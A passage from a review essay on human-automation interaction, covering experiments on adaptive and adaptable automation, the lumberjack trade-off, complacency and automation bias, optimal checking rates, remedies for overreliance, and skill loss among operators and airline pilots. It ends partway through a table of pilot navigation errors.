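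The shutdown figures are fragile. Each condition had about 128 faults, so the rise from 6 to 11 per cent represents only about six extra shutdowns. One participant had 23 shutdowns after faults, about half the total for all 16 people, so a different participant could have changed the result. Le Blanc and colleagues give averages without significance tests.

The design also favoured manual control. A fault could begin only when every process was in range, so people working by hand always started from a good position. Their processes were out of range for no longer in the minute after a fault (5.8 seconds) than in the minute before a routine change (5.9 seconds). In a real plant, a fault could begin while the operator was already struggling with another problem.

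Participants had plenty of practice with faults, which occurred every ten minutes on average. Time out of range after a fault fell from 15.1 seconds on the first day to 8.1 on the fourth. Operators who have not seen a fault for a year would probably recover more slowly, which would make the penalty for automation larger than it was in this study.

### What choosing costs

The Idaho results combine the effect of having automation with the effect of deciding when to use it. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues separated the two in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* by pairing participants. They had 40 students work on a version of the MATB flying simulation and analysed the results of 36. Half the students could press the space bar whenever they liked to automate the joystick task for ten seconds. For each of the others, the task was automated at the same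 moments as it was for their partner, and they had no control over the timing.

Both partners therefore had the same amount of automation. Those who chose when to use it did worse at keeping the fuel tanks level, with an average error score of 182.8 against 127.7 for their partners. If people were good at judging when they needed help, the choosers should have done better, because their partners got help at moments that suited somebody else. The choosers also rated their workload higher, at 73.5 out of 100 against 60.5. The two groups did not differ significantly on the other measures.

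Bailey and colleagues explain this by the extra work of choosing. Students had to keep checking how well they were doing to know when to press the space bar, and this took attention from the fuel tanks. Students who pressed it more often also reported more workload and did worse at the joystick task. This does not show that pressing was harmful, since struggling students had more reason to ask for help.

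The same researchers ran a companion experiment with an adaptive system. Software used brain activity, measured by electrodes on the scalp, to calculate how engaged the student was and to switch the joystick task between manual and automatic. Again, each student had a partner who received the same switches. Students whose own brain activity controlled the automation did not differ significantly from their partners in performance or workload.

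| | Average workload rating |
|---|---|
| Own brain activity triggers the switches | 58.6 |
| Partner of the above | 63.3 |
| Student chooses when to switch | 73.5 |
| Partner of the above | 60.5 |

The brain-based system may have felt easier simply because students did not have to operate it, not because it chose good moments to switch. All three groups that made no switching decisions gave fairly similar ratings, including the two whose switches followed someone else's needs. Bailey and colleagues instead interpret the gap between 58.6 and 73.5 as an advantage of the brain-based system.

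The design made choosing unusually demanding. Each press brought only ten seconds of help, and most students used it about 7 per cent of the time, or roughly six presses in a 15-minute run. They had to keep deciding whether to press, for about a minute of help in total. A driver who had to switch lane keeping back on every ten seconds would probably prefer to steer unaided. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that longer periods of automation, or letting people decide how long it lasted, might have worked better.

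### Asking the pilot or acting for her

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), an Army study, tested a less demanding way to choose, in which the machine suggests a change and the pilot decides. The participants were 24 US Army aviators with almost 2,600 flight hours on average. Each did four ten-minute runs on the Army's version of the MATB. The automation performed its tasks at about 80 per cent in every run.

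Software estimated the pilot's workload from the tasks in progress. In the runs with voluntary handoffs, a task's switch turned red when the estimated workload was too high, to suggest automating the task, and green when it was too low, to suggest taking the task back. In the runs with forced handoffs, the software made these changes itself and the pilot could not overrule it. The system was therefore adaptable, with prompts, in the voluntary runs and adaptive in the forced runs.

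The averages below combine the runs with and without an extra information panel.

| | Forced | Voluntary | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on understanding the situation | 63.5% | 83.5% | Yes |
| Questions on what was on the screen | 64.0% | 55.5% | Yes |
| Radio task score | 44.3 | 69.2 | Yes |
| Looking time on the fuel task while automated | 25.6% | 13.0% | Yes |
| Self-rated workload (NASA-TLX) | 61.6 | 60.8 | No |
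| Trust questionnaire: system performance (1–7) | 3.95 | 4.19 | No |

Pilots understood the situation better and did much better on the radio task when they controlled the handoffs, but they were worse at reporting what was on the screen. They may have scored higher on understanding partly because one question was about which tasks had been automated during the previous round, and pilots are more likely to remember this if they pressed the switch themselves.

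Vogl and colleagues also conclude that voluntary handoffs improved trust. The trust measures differed significantly when combined, but the only one that differed significantly on its own was the time spent looking at the automated fuel task. Pilots' questionnaire answers about trust barely changed. Looking less at an automated task can reflect well-founded trust, but it can also mean the pilot isn't checking enough, especially when the automation is far from perfect.

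The study also examined how much information the system should show the pilot. In half the runs, a panel displayed the estimated workload and the limits at which the software would suggest or make a change. Pilots rated their workload about the same with and without the panel. Only two individual workload measures differed significantly, the multitasking score and the score for responding to lights, and both were better with the panel (0.80 against 0.63, and 67.5 against 65.2). These averages do not support Vogl and colleagues' conclusion that the panel raised workload well. They recommend hiding such information during demanding flights unless the pilot asks for it.

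The reported finding on awareness also conflicts with the average scores. Vogl and colleagues write that pilots anticipated events better without the panel, but pilots averaged 63 per cent on the anticipation questions with it and 28.5 per cent without it. The researchers had reversed the sign of several workload scores so that a higher number always meant more workload. This may have led them to misinterpret the direction of the workload effect, but it would not explain the discrepancy in anticipation. Until somebody resolves these discrepancies, the claim that more informative displays burden pilots is best treated as unproven. For the handoff results, the averages and the conclusions agree.

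The Army and NASA-funded studies tested different kinds of choice, which may explain why their results seem to conflict on whether choosing helps. The students in Bailey and colleagues' study had to notice for themselves that they needed help, and decide again each time the help ran out. The Army pilots received a prompt that named the task, and they only had to accept or ignore it. Much of the work of choosing is finding the right moment, and a prompt removes most of that work.

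Losing the choice also mattered less in the earlier study, where the students' partners had only one task that switched, its effect was obvious on the screen, and it came back after ten seconds. In the Army study, the software could take away or return any of four tasks. A pilot who has not noticed that the radio is hers again will miss the next call, which would explain why forced handoffs hurt the radio scores most. Choosing can therefore add work and still help operators keep track of who is doing what. A prompt that waits for consent seems a reasonable way to get that benefit with less added work, although neither experiment compared prompted with unprompted choice.

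Other direct comparisons of adaptive and adaptable systems have had mixed results. According to the review by Saghafian and colleagues, Sauer and colleagues (2013) found better overall performance when the machine controlled the level of automation, but lower workload, better awareness and more trust when the operator did. Park and colleagues (2018) found better performance with an adaptive system than with an adaptable one, and lower workload on both ratings and objective measures. Chen and colleagues (2017) found that neither approach maximised performance while maintaining awareness. The workload results conflict, but none of these comparisons showed better routine performance with adaptable systems.

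### Why more automation can make failures worse

Earlier research also found the Idaho pattern, in which automation improves routine work and worsens recovery from faults. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared two or more degrees of automation. A system had a higher degree if the machine had more authority within a stage of the task, or if it also took over later stages, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information.

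Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by results, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A value of +1 means the measure always rose with more automation, −1 means it always fell, and 0 means there was no consistent relation.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
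| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit of more automation in routine work was fairly clear, but the harm after failures was weaker and less consistent. Five of the nine experiments that tested recovery found that recovery was worse with more automation.

The trade-off looked much steeper in experiments where the higher degree of automation moved from analysing information to choosing what to do. There the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who still choose the actions themselves keep a better grasp of the situation. If so, operators who let the machine do the routine work but keep the final decision, as most did in the Fribourg experiments, may have made a sensible compromise. But only two of the experiments behind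 the −0.90 figure measured recovery, and the same research group ran both.

More recent laboratory work also supports both parts of the trade-off. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) found that people using lower-degree automation in a simulated air traffic control task were faster to resolve the conflicts it missed. In the target-identification experiment in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, people did worse by hand than with automation that asked for their consent or gave them a veto.

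The trade-off applies to adaptable automation because a high level of automation still affects an operator who chooses it. A driver who turns on hands-free driving is as removed from the steering as one whose car turned it on for her. The freedom to choose can help only if she uses it, for example by taking the wheel before a difficult stretch of road or by steering often enough to stay familiar with the car.

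### Does the trade-off hold for experts?

The strongest criticism of the trade-off concerns who took part in the experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only 4 of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. In those four, routine performance improved with more automation for airline pilots, did not change significantly for en-route air traffic controllers or one group of military personnel, and got worse for a second military group, who were planning routes for drones.

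Only the experiment with air traffic controllers tested how people recovered when the automation failed, and it found no effect. The claim that more automation makes recovery worse therefore rested almost entirely on evidence from students who had learned a task in a few hours. Experts may cope better because they know what normal operation looks like and have practised working without automation.

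Jamieson and Skraaning also report their own study, which compared four levels of automation for carrying out written procedures. Licensed nuclear operators took part in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. Routine performance and workload did not change significantly, and situation awareness improved with more automation, the reverse of what the trade-off predicts. The study was one of a series of control-room studies going back to 1997 that, according to Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, led to their disillusionment with level of automation models.

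These results are a good reason not to assume that laboratory findings apply to professionals, but they do not show that professionals are unaffected. A zero under the ranking method means only that the differences were not statistically significant, and experiments with experts tend to be small, so they can easily miss a real effect. Onnasch, Wickens and their co-authors have since accepted that the shortage of real operators was a drawback of the meta-analysis.

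In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested the predictions directly, again with expert operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator, and found no trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment was not a proper test because the degree of automation had made no difference in it.

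The reply has some merit. A trade-off requires both a gain and a loss, and if extra automation does not help operators in routine work, it may not have changed their job enough to affect recovery either. An experiment without that gain cannot show how much recovery suffers when there is one. But accepting the reply also means accepting that the model failed to predict routine performance. It is supposed to predict that more automation will help with routine work, and for these experts it did not, so a designer who relied on the model would have expected a benefit that did not occur.

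Jamieson and Skraaning think the idea of levels is itself at fault, because real systems combine many automatic functions that do not fit on one scale. They cite a US Federal Aviation Administration working group, which found that several airlines had first given their pilots rigid definitions of levels. After using these in training and in flight, the airlines concluded that the functions could not be ranked so simply, since pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions separately and in different combinations. The airlines dropped the fixed levels and let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation.

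## Overreliance: complacency and automation bias

Pilots who choose their own combination of automatic functions also have to decide how closely to watch each one. Overreliance means relying on automation more than its reliability warrants. Missing an autopilot fault does not by itself prove that a pilot relied on the autopilot too much. To show that, an investigator needs a standard, such as how well the pilot could have done by relying on the autopilot less, given what she knew at the time.

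Suppose an aid is right in 95 of 100 two-way choices and an operator working alone is right in 80. If she has no way to check the aid, she should follow it every time and accept the five errors. If she could check each answer in two seconds and catch most of those errors, following it blindly would be overreliance, even though the aid is just as reliable.

### Four explanations for a missed failure

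Complacency means checking automation less often than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. If a heater controller fails about once a day and an overheated tank ruins the batch, an operator who leaves the controller unwatched for a shift because it worked yesterday is complacent. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring this tendency, definitions generally also require that the lack of checking lead to a failure in performance.

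Automation bias means following a wrong recommendation (a commission error) or missing a problem the automation did not report (an omission error) instead of using other available evidence. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe a 2001 experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the wings or tail. When its advice was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed it even though the aircraft's movements contradicted it.

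Distraction has a different cause. A driver reading a text message may miss a lane-keeping failure, but she might also have read the message while steering by hand. Her reliance on the car explains the miss only if she would have watched the road had she been steering herself.

Finally, the operator may have delegated reasonably and been unlucky. A pilot dealing with an engine fire might leave the fuel pumps on automatic and not check them for five minutes. If a pump fails in that time, she will notice late, but watching the pumps would have been a poor use of her attention.

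Complacency and automation bias overlap, because someone who accepts an automated diagnosis without checking it shows both. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues separate them by the kind of failure, treating wrong advice as a test of automation bias and missing advice as a test of complacency.

### Constant and varying reliability

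*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provides the classic evidence of complacency. Forty people took part in two experiments, using a flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. In the main comparison, they tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored a set of gauges for malfunctions. The automation's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, either stayed constant or alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

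*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the first of these experiments, with 24 adults. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. The automation caught 14 of them at high reliability (87.5 per cent) and 9 at low reliability (56.25 per cent), leaving the participant to catch the other two or seven. To do so, the participant had to notice within ten seconds that a pointer had moved off centre, while a green "OK" light stayed on. The experimenters told participants to focus on tracking and fuel, but warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it.

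In the first ten minutes, the two groups did not differ significantly. In every later block, the group whose automation varied in reliability caught significantly more failures. Their detection rate passed 80 per cent after the fourth block, while the rate in the constant-reliability group stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off. The constant-reliability group then improved but still did not catch up with the other group.

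When the automation's reliability was constant, participants' performance did not differ significantly whether it caught 87.5 or 56.25 per cent of malfunctions. The subgroups were small, but this result counts against the explanation that participants did better with varying reliability because they had more failures to practise on. Those with constant low reliability faced the most failures and still did poorly. Parasuraman and colleagues instead suggest that people form a view of a device when they first encounter it, and that this view hardens if the device keeps behaving the same way.

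Later findings are less consistent about how the level of reliability affects complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when reliability was lower, though still fewer than people who did the task by hand. The Fribourg experiments found complacency when the system was highly reliable, and they compared levels of reliability further apart than those in the gauge-monitoring task.

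All these systems failed far more often than real ones do. Even at the "high" reliability of 87.5 per cent, participants faced 12 failures an hour. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that complacency could also be a problem at 99 per cent or above, but their experiment did not test this.

### Why attention drifts away

Participants in the 1993 study detected failures very efficiently when monitoring the gauges was their only task, whether or not reliability varied. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) treats this result as central and explains both complacency and automation bias mainly by how operators allocate their attention.

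An operator with three tasks can look at only one display at a time. She finds something to correct each time she looks at a manual task, but usually finds nothing wrong when she looks at an automated one. She therefore gains by moving attention to the manual tasks, and this does no harm as long as the automation works. Manzey and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop, in which every cross-check she skips without harm encourages her to skip another. An operator whose only task is to monitor the automation has much less to gain by looking away.

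The account also explains why Parasuraman and Manzey found these errors in experts as well as novices. An expert knows better what a failure looks like, but she still has to look at the right display to see it, and years of trouble-free operation give her more reason to look elsewhere. Practice and instructions did little to prevent the errors in the studies Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed. Operators told to check carefully still have other tasks to do, and their own experience is that checking finds nothing.

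However, competing tasks cannot be the whole explanation. The University of California, Santa Barbara, describes a study by Casner and Schooler in which pilots monitoring a flight reported unrelated thoughts up to 50 per cent of the time when nothing interrupted them. Overall, they missed 25 per cent of the altitude crossings they were supposed to monitor. The gauge-monitoring participants may have stayed alert because they had failures to catch every few minutes, whereas a quiet flight offers little to hold anyone's attention.

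*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* tested 16 volunteers at ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, and found that their mind wandering did not depend on the system's reliability. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result gives some reason to treat mind wandering and complacency as separate problems.

Some people may also be more prone to complacency than others. MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, describes a 20-item questionnaire meant to measure this. One question is whether people save time by using a cash machine instead of a bank teller. The answers show people's attitudes to machines, which are only loosely related to how often they check the machines.

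### Looking without seeing

Manzey and colleagues recorded what people checked as well as what they missed. In their study, 56 engineering students supervised a space capsule's simulated life-support system. When a fault occurred, participants had to identify it and order the right repair, while also logging carbon dioxide readings and responding to an icon. They could click on any instrument to see its reading for ten seconds.

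One group worked entirely by hand. The other three had an aid that diagnosed each fault. For one of these groups it gave only the diagnosis, for another it also listed the necessary actions, and for the third it carried them out once the participant had confirmed. The experimenters told participants that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check its diagnoses. The aid diagnosed the first 18 faults correctly and the nineteenth incorrectly.

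| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and advice | Diagnosis, advice and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to identify a fault | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

Only 1 of the 14 people working by hand misdiagnosed the same fault, so many of the people the aid misled could probably have found the answer themselves.

Participants kept opening about 93.5 per cent of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis, so the checking records do not show general neglect. They gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, which was a sensible saving. However, on the most complicated faults, participants with the most automated aid looked at the readings but often skipped the test actions that would have distinguished two similar faults.

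Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while people who caught the error spent more time. Manzey and colleagues interpret this as looking at the readings without taking them in. The timing is weak evidence by itself, because people who noticed a contradiction would naturally stop to study it.

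A second experiment tested the idea more directly. Eighty-eight students used the most automated aid, and the experimenters stopped the simulation as soon as each student had responded to a wrong diagnosis. Eleven accepted the diagnosis, six without checking it fully and five after opening everything they needed to check it. Four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings.

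Three people recalled a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the wrong diagnosis, when the flow was much lower. Another possible explanation for this error is that they took in the true reading and then misremembered it after accepting the aid's answer. In either case, a log of mouse clicks would have recorded a complete check.

Whether participants relied on the aid too much is also debatable. Someone who accepted every diagnosis in the first experiment would have been right about 18 of 19 faults, or 95 per cent. The group working by hand averaged 91 per cent in the same part of the experiment. Accepting every diagnosis without checking would therefore have been more accurate than working by hand, though less accurate than using the aid and checking it properly.

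### How often an operator should check

In 2000, Moray and Inagaki raised the main objection to research on complacency. They argued that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because even an operator who checks at the best possible rate will sometimes be looking elsewhere when something fails. To show complacency, researchers have to work out how often the operator should have checked and show that the operator checked less often than that.

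For a simple decision, the operator should check whenever

chance of failure × cost of missing it > cost of checking

Suppose the automation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any minute. A check takes 2 units of effort and lost work combined, and always catches a failure in time.

| Cost of a missed failure | Expected loss per minute without checking | Cost of checking each minute | Reasonable choice |
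|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 2 | Do not check |
| 20,000 | 2 | 2 | Either |
| 100,000 | 10 | 2 | Check |

Two operators could behave identically and miss the same failure, yet only the one who stood to lose 100,000 would be complacent. The operator and the public may also lose different amounts from the same failure. If a chemical leak would cost her 5,000 in lost pay but cost the neighbouring town 100,000, not checking is reasonable given her loss but unreasonable given the town's. She has not misjudged the machine, so the remedy may be to change her incentives or make checking easier.

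In practice, the choice is usually how often to check. If damage builds up at a steady rate until somebody notices the failure, the cheapest interval between checks is approximately

interval = √[2 × cost of a check ÷ (failure rate × damage per minute)]

With the same failure rate and checking cost, and damage of 100 units a minute, the operator should check every 20 minutes. If the system became ten times more reliable, she should check about every 63 minutes. She would then take longer on average to notice a failure, even though she had adjusted her checking correctly. Slower detection with a more reliable system is therefore not enough to show complacency.

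The objection applies to the 1993 study, which counted missed failures. Each failure lasted ten seconds, so someone who looked at the gauges briefly every 20 seconds would catch about half. The experimenters had asked participants to concentrate on other tasks and, as far as the 1992 account shows, had not said how much a missed failure mattered. But participants whose automation varied in reliability caught far more failures without doing significantly worse at tracking or fuel management. Extra checking seems to have interfered little with their other tasks, which suggests that the constant-reliability group could also have checked more.

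*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied a more detailed model of checking costs to earlier data from such a simulation. Unlike in the simple formula above, the best checking strategy in this model was the same at every level of reliability. People using automation with constant, high reliability monitored it less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient over time. Growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

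Moray and Inagaki also objected to the blame implied by the word "complacency". Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes them as saying that supposedly complacent behaviour may be the fault of poor system design. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a Georgetown University report, likewise looks for causes in technical design and organisations as well as in users. Investigators also use "complacency" for accidents that involve no automation. In one British near miss, railway workers returned to a site along a line with trains running because they had walked it safely earlier that day, and the whole team called this complacency.

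### When the operator picks the level

With adaptable automation, the operator chooses the level of automation, and that level can then make her less vigilant. She may intend to keep checking when she switches it on, but an hour later, with other work to do and no failures so far, she may check much less without having decided to. She can change the level but may not reconsider it, and most Fribourg operators rarely switched.

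The reason for switching also matters. The Army aviators followed prompts more often when they felt busy, which is also when a pilot has the least attention left to check the automation.

The design of each level of automation also affects how carefully people check. In the life-support experiment, participants whose aid acted on confirmation could finish sooner by confirming quickly, and they spent less time verifying than people who received only a diagnosis. In an earlier study by Lorenz and colleagues with a similar task, the most automated aid acted by itself after a fixed interval unless the operator vetoed it. Its users spent more time cross-checking than users of a less automated aid, perhaps because they could not save time by confirming early and so used the interval to check. Manzey and colleagues caution that practice effects and differences in time pressure make the Lorenz result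 hard to interpret.

### Evidence for the remedies

Experiencing a failure is among the best-supported remedies for overreliance. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, half the participants received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session.

| Correct diagnoses before the final error | No earlier error | One earlier error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 followed it | 0 of 22 followed it |
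| 20 | 3 of 22 followed it | 2 of 22 followed it |

Overall, 20 per cent of people who had not encountered an earlier error followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 5 per cent of those who had. In the groups that worked for two hours, people who had encountered an early error checked 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0 per cent for the others. Those who had encountered an early error slowly regained their trust but kept checking just as thoroughly.

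An automation failure can quickly change how operators behave. In *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005) gave 20 students a simulated car that followed the vehicle ahead and sounded an alert when that vehicle braked hard. Without alerts, students took 1.62 seconds to brake. After a series of correct alerts they took 1.29 seconds, but when an alert failed to sound they took 2.63 seconds. For ten of them, the alert failed again in the next trial, and their braking time fell from 3.25 seconds at the first failure to 1.73 at the second.

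Trust ratings soon recovered, and Inagaki and colleagues took this to mean that the extra vigilance would not last. That inference is doubtful because participants in the life-support experiment kept checking after their trust had returned. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show what happens over months.

Training with failures seems to protect people mainly against the kind of failure they have practised. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained some of their 24 participants with an aid that missed faults. They only told the others that failures might occur. Training with the faulty aid reduced omission errors, but it did not reduce complacency about the aid's diagnoses or stop people from following wrong ones.

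Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) found something similar when they trained 45 people on a process-control simulation and tested them a week later. During training, each group used automation that was perfect, missed faults or misdiagnosed them. People who had trained with missed faults were especially likely to accept a misdiagnosis in the test. Training also led to different levels of trust between the groups, but these differences disappeared during the test. Training should therefore include every kind of failure that matters, which is difficult when designers have not foreseen them all.

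Telling people how reliable the system is takes less effort, but a general warning is not enough. Manzey and colleagues warned every participant, yet in the first experiment over 40 per cent of those with an aid still followed its wrong diagnosis. Stating the aid's confidence in each case could help more, because the operator could use it to decide where to focus her effort, but only if confidence is lower when the aid is wrong and people use the information well. In Zhou's baggage-screening experiment, students who received graded messages from the most reliable aid performed worse than the aid alone.

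Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) provide direct support for periodically returning operators to manual work. Their participants monitored an automated engine display while doing other tasks by hand. After controlling the engine display themselves for ten minutes, they detected significantly more automation failures than before. In an experiment from the 1992 report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 18 people switched between manual and automatic work about every ten minutes. They showed no lasting loss of performance on returning to manual control, but they reported only 25 to 50 per cent of the small deviations in the automated tasks. Frequent switching did not make them monitor closely, although the experimenters had deliberately avoided encouraging them to look for deviations.

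Under adaptable automation, operators could schedule their own manual periods. Most don't change the automation level often, so they might need a reminder, which they should be able to postpone when taking over would be dangerous.

Forced checks are harder to recommend without further testing. A system could wait to act until the operator had opened the relevant readings, but 11 people in the first life-support experiment had opened all of them and still accepted the wrong diagnosis. Asking the operator to enter the reading or give her own diagnosis before seeing the aid's might work better. Either would take time, so they make most sense where errors have serious consequences and decisions are not urgent.

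When there is no time to check, a technical backup may be safer than a vigilant human. Inagaki and colleagues simulated two cars travelling at 100 kilometres per hour, 50 metres apart, when the one in front braked hard. In one setting, 5,000 runs produced 1,280 collisions when the emergency brake waited two seconds for the driver to respond, and none when it acted as soon as the alert sounded. These figures depend on invented rules for how drivers lose and regain vigilance, and on the assumption that the brake always works, so they illustrate the danger of waiting for a driver but do not predict accident rates.

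### Underusing a good aid

Measures against overreliance can also make people ignore good advice. If an aid is right 95 per cent of the time, an operator working alone is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, they will disagree in 23 of every 100 cases, and the aid will be right in 19 of those. If the operator follows her own judgement in a random half of the disagreements, she will catch two of the aid's errors but reject about ten of its correct answers. Her accuracy will be 87.5 per cent, whereas always following the aid would give 95 per cent.

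In *Ironic Efficiency in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2021), Bartlett and McCarley compared how well people did with an aid against how well they could have done by combining its advice with their own judgement in the best way. People fell further short of this ideal with a highly reliable aid than with a less reliable one, though they still benefited from the better aid.

Operators may underuse imperfect aids partly because they underestimate them, especially if nobody tells them how often they were wrong to overrule one. Underuse is also harder for investigators to see than overreliance, because there may be no single event to investigate when an operator rejects good advice and does slightly worse on hundreds of ordinary decisions. By contrast, when an operator follows a bad recommendation into an accident, the recommendation is on record.

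## Skill loss when the machine does the work

An operator who overrules a good aid loses some accuracy but keeps practising her own judgement. If she hands the work to the aid for years, she may struggle when she has to take it back. She may still have the skill, or may never have had it, but people tend to call any such struggle "skill loss".

### Decay, missing skill and lost awareness

A skill decays when someone who once had it stops using it. A driver who drove on snow every winter loses some of that skill after she moves to a warm country. Her son, who learned to drive there, never acquired the skill, so refresher training cannot restore it. Temporary loss of awareness differs from both. After an hour of hands-free driving, she may steer as well as ever but not know that there is a lorry beside her.

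*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how operators of manually controlled plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They needed time to build up a mental set of predictions and decisions about the plant. Someone who takes over suddenly from automation has to act without them, however skilled she is. Griffiths and colleagues also describe impaired awareness as the usual theoretical explanation for slow recovery after a failure. Most laboratory experiments on automation failure last a few hours at most, so they can show lost awareness but hardly any skill decay.

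Even specialists mix up these causes. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* gives the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 as an example of skill degradation. But the contributing cause it quotes from the accident report is the absence of any training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude, so the pilots had not been taught the skill and could not have lost it.

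Operators may be more likely to lack manual skills the longer a job has been automated. According to Macroresilience's *Deskilling and The Cul-de-Sac of Near Perfect Automation*, the first people to supervise an automated system do well because they learned the job by hand. A derivatives trader who started with simple pricing tools can usually sense when a complex system is malfunctioning, but one who has only used the complex system may not. Bainbridge raised the same concern about process plants in 1983.

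The type of skill also matters. Manual control means moving a wheel, valve or throttle by the right amount at the right time. Diagnosis and planning mean working out what is wrong and what to do next. Poor manual control can make diagnosis harder. An out-of-practice operator may make the plant swing above and below its target, then struggle to tell whether a fault or her own clumsy corrections caused the swings.

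### Bainbridge's argument, step by step

Bainbridge's case against leaving a human in charge of emergencies runs roughly as follows:

1. Automation takes over the routine work.
2. Operators therefore get less practice.
3. Skills deteriorate without practice.
4. The cases left for the operator are the ones the automation cannot handle, and they tend to be the hardest.
5. The operator therefore needs more skill than before, and has less.

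Operators can stay in practice when automation does the routine work if they still have to intervene often. Bainbridge notes that operators whose plant raises alarms all day get plenty of experience controlling it. In a discussion below the Macroresilience essay, Steve Waldman asks whether one pilot could supervise 50 drones, so that she would intervene frequently. If each drone needed help once every 10,000 hours, the pilot would step in about every 200 hours. That would keep her in practice, provided she could cope when two drones needed her at once.

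People who work on cases every day can still get little practice at thinking them through. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, a 2026 review, describes how people substitute a fluent recommendation for their own search and analysis, and make less effort to come up with an alternative. A surgeon who does this could see as many patients as ever but diagnose few of them herself.

Automation mostly leaves the hardest cases to the operator, since something has usually gone wrong when a person has to take over. Automation can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can, so the operator discovers the problem late. But some situations that a machine can't handle are easy for a person. For example, a camera may lose the lane markings on a straight, empty road where any driver could steer.

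An emergency does not always require the operator to do everything by hand. Bainbridge cites a study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots reported planning more during aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was on, apparently because it freed them to think. With adaptable automation, an operator can often keep using the parts that still work and concentrate on the fault, so she may need her diagnostic skill far more than her manual skill.

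Bainbridge's argument gives a good reason to train operators, but it does not show that they would be safer without the automation. For example, if automation cuts the number of emergencies from 100 to 10 but doubles the operator's chance of mishandling each one from 5 to 10 per cent, the expected number of mishandled emergencies still falls from five to one.

### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

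The remaining premise is that unused skills deteriorate, which is much truer of some skills than others. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots had retained their ability to scan instruments and handle the controls surprisingly well, but had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and doing mental calculations.

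Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked whether years of automated flying had a similar effect on pilots who had never stopped working. In a full simulator, they tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. The pilots had spent 73 per cent of those hours in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the aircraft along it.

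To test manual control, the researchers had pilots follow a route from the computer with different amounts of steering help. The table shows their errors during the arrival phase. The right-hand column gives the errors when flying without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows pilots how to move the controls.

| Error during arrival | Autopilot on | Flown by hand from basic instruments |
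|---|---|---|
| Off course | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Speed wrong by more than 10 knots | 4 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Altitude wrong by more than 300 feet | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 |

Pilots made more errors when flying by hand, but the difference was not significant. They had more trouble after abandoning a landing, when events happen quickly. Across the two hand-flown conditions, they missed 14 of 64 speed targets in that phase.

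The researchers then took away the computer and asked pilots to navigate with radio beacons and paper charts.

| Navigation task | Errors |
|---|---|
| Tuning in a beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Keeping to assigned altitudes | 5 of 32 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Reaching the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
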